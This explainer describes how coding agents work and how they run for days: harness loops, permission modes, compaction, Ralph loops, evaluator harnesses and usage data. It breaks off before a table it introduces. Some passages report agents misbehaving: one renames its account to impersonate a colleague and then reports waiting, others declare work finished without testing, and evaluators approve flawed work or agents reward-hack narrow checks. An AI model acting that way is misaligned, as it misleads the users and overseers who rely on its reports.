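# Coding agents that run for days: personal software, large data jobs, and how fast their abilities have grown since 2024

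## What a coding agent is and how it does a task

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects software by itself. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as a description of a bug or of an app they want. The agent then reads files, changes them, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next, until it has a result to return. The best-known examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Programmers use agents to repair and extend existing software. People also use them to build apps for themselves and to process large amounts of data, and some runs now last for days.

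In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent uses a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. The model can only produce text, so it cannot act without tools. Other software has to turn its text into a changed file or a running program.

### Completion, chat and agents

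Code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot, which came out in 2021, suggest the next few lines of code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can write a whole function on request, but the person still has to paste it into the project, run it, and copy any error message back into the chat. An agent does these steps itself. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) makes the same distinction between chat assistants, which give advice, and agents, which can inspect a project, edit its files, run tests and revise their own work.

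The online survey *Coding Agents* ranks tools by when users check the work and how much they check at once. Users of code completion judge one suggestion at a time, and chatbot users judge one block of code at a time. Users of the more independent agents see only a finished pull request, which is a proposal to merge a batch of changes into a project.

A coding agent can use the same model as a chat window, but the agent can also do things that make up much of programming, such as finding the right file, running tests and reading errors. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka suggests in *Components of A Coding Agent* that this is why Claude Code and Codex can seem much more capable than the same models in plain chat.

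### One bug fix, step by step

A small repair from March 2024 shows the whole cycle. Cognition, a start-up, had built an agent named Devin and tried it on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from popular open-source Python projects. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) includes a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report suggested a line of code to add, but the line was wrong in the place described because it used a variable that the program had not yet defined. Devin got only the text of the bug report and a copy of the project, with no further help.

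Like most software projects, scikit-learn is under **version control**. The program git saves successive states of the files, called commits, so that people can compare them or return to an older one. Agents can also read recent commits to learn what work is in progress. To keep Devin from seeing the real fix, Cognition deleted the later commits, which contained it, and cut the copy's link to the online original. Devin worked on the copy inside a **sandbox**, a closed-off computing environment that limits the damage a mistaken command can do.

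Coding agents carry out the next steps in much the same way. Marco Tulio Valente built a small teaching agent called Ark and found that it shares its basic loop with Codex's command-line version and with OpenCode, a popular open-source agent (*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, 2026). In all three, the software around the model, called the **harness**, first assembles a prompt. Codex's prompt contains general instructions, the available tools, the permissions in force, any instructions the user keeps for the project, the current folder and, at the end, the request itself (Michael Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). The harness sends all this to the model as **tokens**, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. Willison's example in *How coding agents work*, "the cat sat on the ", comes to six tokens. The model returns new tokens one at a time, and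 software translates them back into text.

For a bug like this one, the model's first response would usually be a request for information, such as a search of the project for the variable's name. Such a request is a **tool call**, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, not the model, a distinction that UT Austin's teaching slides *Coding agent fundamentals* test students on. The harness first checks the request. Raschka lists typical checks: whether the tool exists, whether the inputs are valid, whether a person must approve, and whether the file lies inside the project. The harness then runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next.

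Edits work in much the same way. Devin's first edit copied the line exactly from the bug report. A harness can block some careless edits, but not this kind. Valente noticed that the model in Ark sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, and added a rule to Ark's standing instructions requiring the model to read a file before changing it.

A **test suite** is a set of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. Next, Devin added the test code from the bug report to the project's test file, ran it, and got errors, which went into the prompt like any other tool result. Devin corrected the line and ran the test again, and this time the test passed. An agent's loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message, such as "I fixed the bug", instead of a tool call. Control then goes back to the user.

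Anthropic's 2026 documentation, *How Claude Code works*, gives nearly the same sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. This loop has hardly changed since Devin's repair, although the models have changed enormously.

### When the agent stops and when the work is right

A model's closing message is weak evidence that the bug is gone, and Cognition did not rely on it. After each run, its staff restored the original test files in case Devin had altered them, applied Devin's changes to a clean copy, and added the tests that came with the human fix. They counted the case as solved only if every test passed.

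Valente tested Ark on ten small maintenance tasks for an imaginary online shop, which ChatGPT generated from a set of design rules. Each task came with some tests that the agent could see and others that it could not. Ark solved eight of the ten. One of those, repairing an off-by-one error in the catalogue's page numbering, took six tool calls, 2,430 tokens and 18 seconds. One of the two unsolved tasks was to make the shop reject orders without a customer. After the agent's repair, the program still failed with the wrong type of error when a customer record had no identification number, and a hidden test caught it. In the other, the agent renamed a function but left one file calling it by the old name. Both changes passed the visible tests, so a user who looked only at those would have missed the failures. The score means little, because Valente used only ten tasks, one cheap model and a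 single attempt at each.

The agent spent 18 seconds working on the repair, which is its run time. The time horizon, the usual measure of how long a task agents can complete, is instead based on how long a skilled person would need to do a task.

### The harness

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, who read the source code of eleven agents, use the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Some writers say "scaffold" for much the same thing. They divide a harness into seven parts:

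- the loop itself, with its rules for stopping
- the connection to the model
- the tools
- the management of memory and context
- safety and permissions
- the coordination of several agents
- the means by which users add functions of their own

How much of this an agent needs to fix bugs is debatable. Ark's loop is 18 lines long. The agent mini-SWE-agent covers all seven parts, some of them barely, in about 100 lines, and its makers report SWE-bench scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues warn that those scores come from different models and dates. They conclude that the extra code in commercial products is mostly for safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility. The number of tools also varies widely. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts 34 in Google's Gemini CLI, 23 in Codex and four by default in the command-line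 version of OpenHands, an open-source agent.

Raschka speculates that a good open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, would do about as well as the leading commercial models if it had an equally good harness. There is firmer evidence that some parts of a harness matter more than others. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software improved a harness that began with a single tool. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and the code that sits between model and tools, not from changes to the written instructions alone.

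The protections in a harness have gaps. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy later, but it has no comparable way to undo a change to a remote database or a live website.

### The context window, cost and subagents

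The harness sends the full record every time, so the prompt grows with each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the first request is 1,000 tokens long, the second is 2,000, and a run of *n* steps sends 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. A run of 100 steps sends 5.05 million tokens, although the record at the end is only 100,000 tokens long.

Providers make this affordable through prompt caching, which stores the computation for the opening stretch of a prompt and reuses it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for one of its newest models, lists input tokens at $8 per million and cached tokens at $0.20 per million. At those rates, the 5.05 million tokens would cost about $40 without caching and about $1.80 with it, excluding the model's output and any charge for filling the cache. The saving depends on the start of the prompt staying exactly the same. Codex once lost it because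 a bug listed some tools in a varying order.

Caching does not help with the other limit, the **context window**, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time, input and output together. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which can fill the window. Rombaut (2026) observed in *Inside the Scaffold* that Mini-SWE-agent crashes when this happens. Most harnesses shorten or summarise the record before the window fills, and long runs depend on how well they do this.

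An agent can save space in its context window by starting a **subagent**, a second agent with its own context window, to do a limited job. In the scikit-learn repair, a subagent could have read twenty files to find the faulty one and returned a two-line answer, keeping the other nineteen out of the main record. Raschka says subagents need limits, such as being allowed to read files but not change them. Without limits, they repeat each other's work, edit the same files or start more subagents. Of the 13 open-source agents Rombaut studied, five could explicitly start subagents.

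### History: 2024 and 2025

The first product marketed as an autonomous software engineer was Devin, which Scott Wu (2024) announced on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. On a random quarter of SWE-bench, it solved 79 of 570 problems (13.86%), with at most 45 minutes for each. The best earlier system had solved 1.96%, or 4.80% when told which files to edit. Early customers also found that Devin failed most tasks. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, gave it 20 tasks at their company, Answer.AI, and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results. Devin copied data from the note-taking app Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of a person's attention. But it also spent more than a day trying to set up several apps on a hosting service in a way that the service does not allow. The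 team was most frustrated by the time they spent trying to rescue failed attempts, and they found no way to predict which tasks would work. A developer at Liquid AI, tuliren (2024), in *Testing Devin*, spent $212 on ten tasks and got one complete success, on the simplest task, and one partial success. Both trials were small and the testers chose their own tasks, but Devin completed few of the tasks in either.

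In 2025 agents moved into the programmer's command line and into the cloud. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). It ran in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, reported that in early tests it had finished in one pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Users could watch it work and step in, which suited people like the Answer.AI team, who had gone back to tools that let the developer steer. OpenAI released Codex CLI, a command-line agent, on 16 April, and a cloud service called Codex on 16 May. The cloud service could work on many tasks in parallel, each in a separate container, or sandbox, which at first had no internet access (OpenAI, *Introducing Codex*, 2025). The name causes some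 confusion because OpenAI had earlier used it for a family of code-writing models, which it retired in March 2023 (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent*, 2025).

### The main agents in late 2026

Claude Code now runs in the terminal, in a desktop app, inside code editors, on the web and from the messaging service Slack. In what Anthropic calls a cloud session, it works on remote computers and continues after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI uses the name Codex for its command-line agent, its cloud service and its extension for the editor VS Code. Google has Gemini CLI, and the French company Mistral has Mistral Vibe. Barbaste and colleagues examined open-source agents including OpenHands, OpenCode, Aider, Pi and Hermes. These products are becoming less separate. OpenHands can use Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably as the underlying agent, and Codex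 can import a user's sessions and settings from Claude Code.

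## What it means for an agent to run unattended for days

An agent in a cloud session can work overnight or for a week while its user does something else. Companies advertise such runs by their length, but "the agent ran for three days" can refer to at least five quantities:

- run time: the clock time an agent spends on a task, which in published figures usually includes waiting for other programs
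- human working time: how long a skilled person would need for the same task
- dependent steps: how many steps in a row build on the results of earlier ones
- time between interventions: how long the agent continues before a person approves, corrects or redirects something
- agent-hours: the run times of several agents added together

The time an agent runs can differ greatly from the time a person would need for the same work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might do eight hours of human work in two. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the share of individual Codex users who submit tasks that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6% between December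 2025 and May 2026.

One person's code changes in a single day can amount to more than 24 hours of human work. The research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex's public code and had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

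METR says its time horizon measures human working time, not how long an agent can act by itself.

In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) adds a further meaning, "persistent agency", in which an agent keeps its memory and identity from one task to the next. Osmani distinguishes this from reasoning over many dependent steps and from running a process for days. A persistent agent may be available for a month but work for only an hour of that time.

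### Waiting, repetition and dependence

An agent that starts a two-day simulation and waits for the result has a run time of two days, but the model may be active for only a few minutes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working towards a stated condition, describes check-ins during such waits, in which the agent looks at whatever is still running. By default, an otherwise idle session gets three check-ins, about 30 minutes, 90 minutes and three and a half hours after the wait begins. The agent then does nothing until the simulation ends or the user returns.

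Shorter waits of this kind occur in practice. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, part of a company that analyses how software teams work, examined a small sample of very long Claude Code runs. One lasted more than three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process. In another, the agent woke every ten minutes to check something and produced no output. A person would also have had to wait for the build, so the time was not necessarily wasted, but the three-hour run is not evidence that the agent can keep working sensibly on a hard problem for that long.

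Repetition also makes runs longer without making the task harder. METR, for example, counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Those problems could be split among many people or agents, while METR's tasks are meant to be harder to split. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

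An error does more damage when later steps depend on it. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will solve about 999 of 1,000 separate one-step problems. If each of the 1,000 steps depends on the one before, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of a correct final result is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Agents do repair some mistakes, as Devin did in the scikit-learn example after its test failed, so their chances are better than this when a test or error message exposes the mistake.

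A hundred agents working for one day add up to 2,400 agent-hours. That total is useful for estimating the bill, but no agent has worked for more than a day. The longest chain of dependent steps may be an hour long if the agents are solving separate problems, but it can be longer than any single agent's run if each agent builds on what others have finished.

A run can also be long because it is going badly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, of which only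 the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything in the outside systems.

Wang and colleagues therefore call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of earlier results, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. They do not define it by the number of steps or hours. By their definition, three hours of debugging can be a longer task than two days of waiting.

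### The 30-hour and 16-day runs

In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, published in September 2025, Anthropic said it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The announcement does not identify the tasks or give their results, cost or the number of times a person stepped in.

News reports gave some of the missing details. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, wrote that the model had built an entire application with "minimal oversight", which implies some oversight. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) compared the 30 hours with seven for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Osmani later wrote that one such run produced an 11,000-line chat application similar to Slack. If that run took about 30 hours, the agent produced an average of six lines of the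 finished application a minute. Models write much faster than that, so most of the time presumably went on planning, testing, rewriting or waiting. None of these accounts gives the time a human would need to build the same application, so the 30 hours cannot be compared with a time horizon.

The start-up Factory has published more about its runs in *Introducing Missions*, which is dated February 2025 but mentions models that came out in 2026. In a "mission", the user approves a plan, and one agent divides the project into features. A fresh agent session works on each feature, and further sessions test the accumulated work at every milestone. The longest mission ran for 16 days, although a chart caption on the same page gives 14. The median mission lasted about two hours, while 37% lasted more than four hours and 14% more than a day. Factory's ordinary interactive sessions had a median of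 about eight minutes.

Factory says that much of a mission's elapsed time is spent running builds and tests. It describes the user during a mission as a project manager who monitors progress, helps stuck agents and changes direction when priorities change. The 16 days are therefore total run time, and the longest stretch without human help may have been much shorter. AI Council's *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight*, the announcement of a talk by Factory, calls these runs "autonomous", but Factory gives no count of interventions and no success rate. It acknowledges that errors build up in long plans and that agents get stuck on cases a person would handle easily.

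Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, summarises OpenAI's published account of a migration at Asana, which makes work-management software, and gives figures for most of the five quantities. Up to four agents spent two weeks rewriting Asana's tests for a different testing library, at a cost of about $12,000. That is at most 1,344 agent-hours. An engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change. Asana had estimated that a staffed team would need at least five years, though nobody did the work by hand to confirm it. Tests are mostly independent, so the job was probably closer to 1,000 one-hour problems than to a single five-year task.

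### What lets a run continue without a person

Strictly, an unattended run is one in which no person gives any input between the first instruction and the final result. A run is normally interrupted when the harness stops to ask permission for an action, or when the model ends its turn and returns control to the user. In Claude Code, auto mode removes most permission requests, and `/goal` makes the agent start another turn by itself.

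Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands such as copying and moving |
| Plan | Read files and, where auto mode is available, run commands that a second model approves |
| Auto | Take any action that passes background safety checks |
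| Don't ask | Use only the tools that the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything; for isolated containers and virtual machines only |

In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocks those that go beyond the request, involve unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask questions. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature earlier in 2026 as a research preview for one type of subscription. By late 2026, Anthropic had made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code.

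Some actions still need a person in every mode, such as using a tool that the user has marked "always ask". When Claude Code runs from a script with nobody there to answer, it refuses these actions instead of waiting, so the user has to decide beforehand what the agent will need. The agent may be unable to finish if its permissions are too narrow, but if they are too broad, nobody is present to stop a mistake.

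The user also has to decide when the run should end. With `/goal`, they write a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing. After each turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet, or never can. The smaller model cannot open files or run the tests, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation. OpenAI's Codex has had a similar Goal mode in general release since 21 May 2026, according to Vaughan. Moore reports that the code editor Cursor added a `/goal` command in August.

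Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends adding a limit, such as "stop after 5 tries". In Claude Code, this limit is part of the written condition, and the smaller model checks the conversation to see whether the agent has reached it. Claude Code also ends the goal automatically if the account runs out of credit, the login fails, the chosen model is unavailable, or the context window is full and the harness cannot shorten the record. After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, it retries three times and then pauses. It also hands back control if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, which stops some runs in which the agent only talks about its progress.

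Letting an agent run until its credit runs out is expensive. Osmani warns that an agent without a hard spending cap can use up a week's budget in an afternoon. The `/goal` status display shows how many tokens the run has used, but that helps only if someone checks it.

Other features bring the agent or the person back when needed. Moore describes Cursor agents that resume when something happens in a pull request or a Slack conversation, and Claude Code sessions that can notify each other when they become idle. On some platforms, an agent can wait hours for approval without using computing power, then continue with its memory intact. This wait adds to the run time, even though the person causes the delay.

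The amount of supervision varies. A user can approve every action, read the result of every turn, or check twice a day, as Asana's engineer did. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* uses "management by exception" to describe a person stepping in only when something fails. Many runs that companies call autonomous seem to work this way, but a run in which someone steps in even once is not strictly unattended.

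### How long people leave agents alone

Most usage data measure the turn, the stretch from a user's message to the point where the agent stops. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers agreed to share them, the median was about 20 seconds. Turns of an hour are rare, since only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes in Anthropic's data and 55 minutes in *SWE-chat*. Jellyfish's data from companies measure whole sessions instead. The median session lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted longer than 94 minutes.

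Anthropic found that the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concluded that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. Jellyfish did see a jump in the same measure, which went above 150 minutes soon after Claude Opus 4.7 came out, then settled near 90. Better models and growing trust probably both contribute, but these data cannot separate their effects.

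Experienced users rely less on approving actions in advance and more on watching the agent and stepping in. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Now that auto mode is the default, the share of sessions without manual approval is a weaker sign of trust than it was in February.

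The studies differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of them. Users also corrected, rejected or complained about the result after roughly 46% of prompts. In total, they interrupted or pushed back on about half of all prompts, so ordinary use is very different from leaving an agent alone for a day.

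A short turn can still contain a lot of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Sessions can also stay open much longer than the agent works. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of Claude and Codex workloads, the agent spent most of a session's clock time waiting for the person.

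These figures are a poor guide to how common multi-day runs are. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, and the company says in its study of expertise that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. Anthropic's February study also ended a turn whenever the agent stopped, but with features such as `/goal`, an agent can stop and restart many times without a person. An unattended run of ten hours could therefore appear in the data as dozens of short turns.

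## How an agent keeps working after its context fills up

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's record, a context window of one million tokens fills up after 1,000 steps, and a run of several days can need many more. When the window is full, the harness has to remove something the agent may need later. As the record grows, the model also has more trouble finding and using the parts that matter, so its performance can decline long before the window is full. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "context rot" in *LongHorizon-Harness*. Mistakes also add up over a long run, and a larger window does not prevent that.

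### How errors multiply

Small errors compound over a long task, as in the earlier example of 1,000 dependent steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting all of 100 steps right.

Now suppose a check after each step catches nine mistakes out of ten, and the agent undoes and repeats the step whenever the check fails. If *q* is the chance of a mistake and *d* the chance of catching it, a step ends in an unnoticed mistake with probability *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*). The denominator accounts for repeated attempts that fail the check again. With these numbers the probability is about 0.1% instead of 1%, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 90%. Over 1,000 steps it falls back to about 36%, so the check lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of getting them all right.

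Real checks work less well than this. An agent that misreads the request can correctly complete 100 steps towards the wrong goal, and any tests it writes from the same misreading will pass. Catching a mistake also doesn't help if the agent can't undo it.

### Summaries and clean restarts

The usual response to a full context window is **compaction**. The model summarises the older part of the conversation, the harness replaces that part with the summary, and the same session continues. The alternative is a **context reset**, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty window, giving it a handover document.

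Anthropic has used both compaction and resets. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had advertised as working for more than 30 hours, tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop it, so the team used resets, which did. Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent has only the information in the handover document and project files.

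How well compaction works depends on the model that writes the summaries. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives results for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its token budget for compaction. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The newer models are probably better at searching too, so better summaries may explain only part of the difference.

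Even a good summary leaves things out, and nobody can know in advance which details the agent will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window. The agent can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, but it first has to realise that something is missing. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

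Keeping unneeded material from entering the window also helps. An agent that needs one column of a large table can write a short program to extract it, so the rest of the table never enters the window. Anthropic reports that letting Opus 4.6 filter its tools' output this way raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%.

### Notes, commits and tests

An agent can store large amounts of information on disk and read back only what it needs. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, from November 2025, describes a harness built on this idea. In the first session, an "initializer" agent prepares a progress log, a list of required features that often has more than 200 items, and a script that starts the software and runs basic tests. It doesn't write any features. In each later session, the agent starts with an empty context window, reads the log and the git history, does a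 limited piece of work and updates the log.

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* identifies two common failures that the feature list addresses. Later agents saw how much already existed and declared the whole project finished, or marked a feature as complete without testing it end to end.

In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (2026), Derrick Choi of OpenAI explains how he used four files to keep an agent on track for about 25 hours. The agent, Codex running the model GPT-5.3-Codex, had to build a design tool from an empty project.

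- The specification listed the goals, the things not to build, and the conditions for calling the work done.
- The plan divided the work into milestones, each with commands to check it.
- The runbook told the agent to follow the plan, keep its changes small and run the checks after each milestone.
- The status file recorded progress, decisions and known problems, so that Choi could leave for hours and still follow what had happened.

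The agent used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The tool could edit drawings, synchronise changes between browser tabs and export designs as code, though Choi says it was not ready for production. Choi did not repeat the run without the files, so it is unclear how much they helped.

Notes help only if the agent writes down the right things. Anthropic had models play Pokémon with a folder for their notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files, including one with lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges.

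An agent that commits its work to version control each time the tests pass can return to the last good commit instead of trying to repair a bad change. Returning to a commit restores only the project's files. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already taken elsewhere, including payments. Ordinary software prevents double payments by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. An agent's model writes the request again each time, and the new version may not match the old key.

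Tests catch later changes that break finished work. Once a feature works, its tests stay in the suite, and the agent runs them again after every change. Choi's plan file added a stop-and-fix rule, which required the agent to fix the problem behind any failed check before starting the next milestone. The agent therefore fixes mistakes when less work has been built on them.

A test covers only what its author thought of. In *Autonomous Long-Running Coding Agents*, Saravia (2026) warns that agents tend to satisfy the easiest reading of a vague check and overfit to a narrow one, which at worst becomes reward hacking. Saravia recommends automatic tests as a minimum, plus a review by another agent for qualities tests cannot capture, such as whether a page matches its intended design.

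### The Ralph loop

The simplest way to combine these pieces is the "Ralph" loop, named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. A short script starts a coding agent with a fixed instruction, waits for it to stop, and then runs a check, such as the test suite. If the check fails, the script restarts the agent with the same instruction and an empty context window. The agent then reads the files and commit history to work out what remains to be done. Osmani says a programmer can build a working version of the loop in an evening with a script and a file of tasks.

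The loop deals with agents that stop too early. According to Saravia, they may do so because they reach a turn limit, run out of context, or settle for a partial solution. Claude Code's `/goal` command works on the same principle, but a small model reads the conversation and decides whether the work is done. A Ralph script runs the tests itself, so it is less likely to accept unfinished work, but it can only use conditions that a program can check. Neither makes the agent better at the task. If the agent cannot solve the problem, or the condition is impossible, the loop spends money until it reaches a limit.

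Larger harnesses use the same structure. *openJiuwen* (2026), from a team at Huawei, describes an inner loop of model and tool calls inside an outer loop. After each inner run, the outer loop either starts another round or stops, depending on whether the task looks complete, how much of the budget remains and any conditions the user has set. It also handles crashes, so that the agent does not mistake a network fault for a bug in its code. The harness scored 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, 3.4 points above the best leaderboard result the team chose for comparison. Most of the bug fixes in that benchmark are far shorter than a run of days, so the score is weak evidence about long runs.

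### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

Many features have no simple test, so something other than a script has to judge them. Agents are poor judges of their own work. Rajasekaran found that they confidently praised results that a person would call mediocre. A separate evaluator also tends to be generous to another model's work, but it is easier to make the evaluator strict than to make an agent strict about its own work.

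The harness that Rajasekaran described in March 2026 therefore has three agents, which communicate by writing and reading files.

**The planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Its instructions are to be ambitious and to describe the product and its overall design but not the details of the code, because a mistake in those details would spread to everything built on them.

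**The builder**, which Rajasekaran calls the generator, receives the specification and works in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". The builder then writes the code, checks it and hands it over.

**The evaluator** receives the contract and the running app. It uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the app as a user would, and also tests the server and the database. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the builder gets a detailed report.

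Rajasekaran gave the harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its games did not work because the characters did not respond to the controls. The harness's planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. The resulting program had better editors and playable games, but it was still rough. Rajasekaran's character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and then got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

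The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the builder to act on. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator found, for example, that the rectangle fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. It also found that the delete key did nothing, because the code expected two things to be selected and a click selected only one.

Getting the evaluator to this level took several rounds of work. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. The final version still missed some bugs in features that took several clicks to reach.

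This comparison covers one run of each kind, judged by the person who built the harness. The harness ran 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much, so the result does not show how well a single agent would have done with $200 to spend on further attempts.

Rajasekaran then simplified the harness for Opus 4.6. The builder no longer worked in sprints, and the evaluator looked at the whole app after a long stretch of building. The new task was to build a music production program that runs in a browser.

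| Stage | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| Building, round 1 | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| Evaluation, round 1 | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Building, round 2 | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Evaluation, round 2 | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Building, round 3 | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Evaluation, round 3 | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

Evaluation made up only about 8% of the direct cost, but the resulting repairs added another $43. In the first round, the evaluator reported that users could not move audio clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The finished program was far from professional, but Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it by giving instructions to its built-in agent. The evaluator could not hear, so it was little help in judging how the music sounded.

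### Harness-of-Harness

Whether the structure helps, or just the extra work, is something that Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, tested directly. Their system, published in September 2026, puts an existing harness such as Codex inside an outer cycle without changing it. Each cycle runs the same model three times, in different roles:

1. A planner reads the specification, the current software and the last test report, and chooses one limited goal. The goal must fix outstanding problems and also add something new, so that the project does not get stuck in endless small repairs.
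2. A developer carries out the plan and tests each change as it goes. It is the only role that can change the software.
3. A tester examines a frozen copy, both by using the software and by reading its code. It records a requirement as met only if it has evidence, and its report goes to the next planner.

The software and the test report carry over to the next cycle, but the conversations do not. If an agent returns its plan or report in the wrong format, the system makes it try again.

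Yan and colleagues tested three pairs of harness and model on three benchmarks. In GameCraft-Bench, the agent builds a playable game from a written description. FrontierSWE contains difficult programming and research tasks. In ProgramBench, the agent recreates a program from its compiled version and documentation. The table compares one pass by the ordinary harness with three cycles of Harness-of-Harness.

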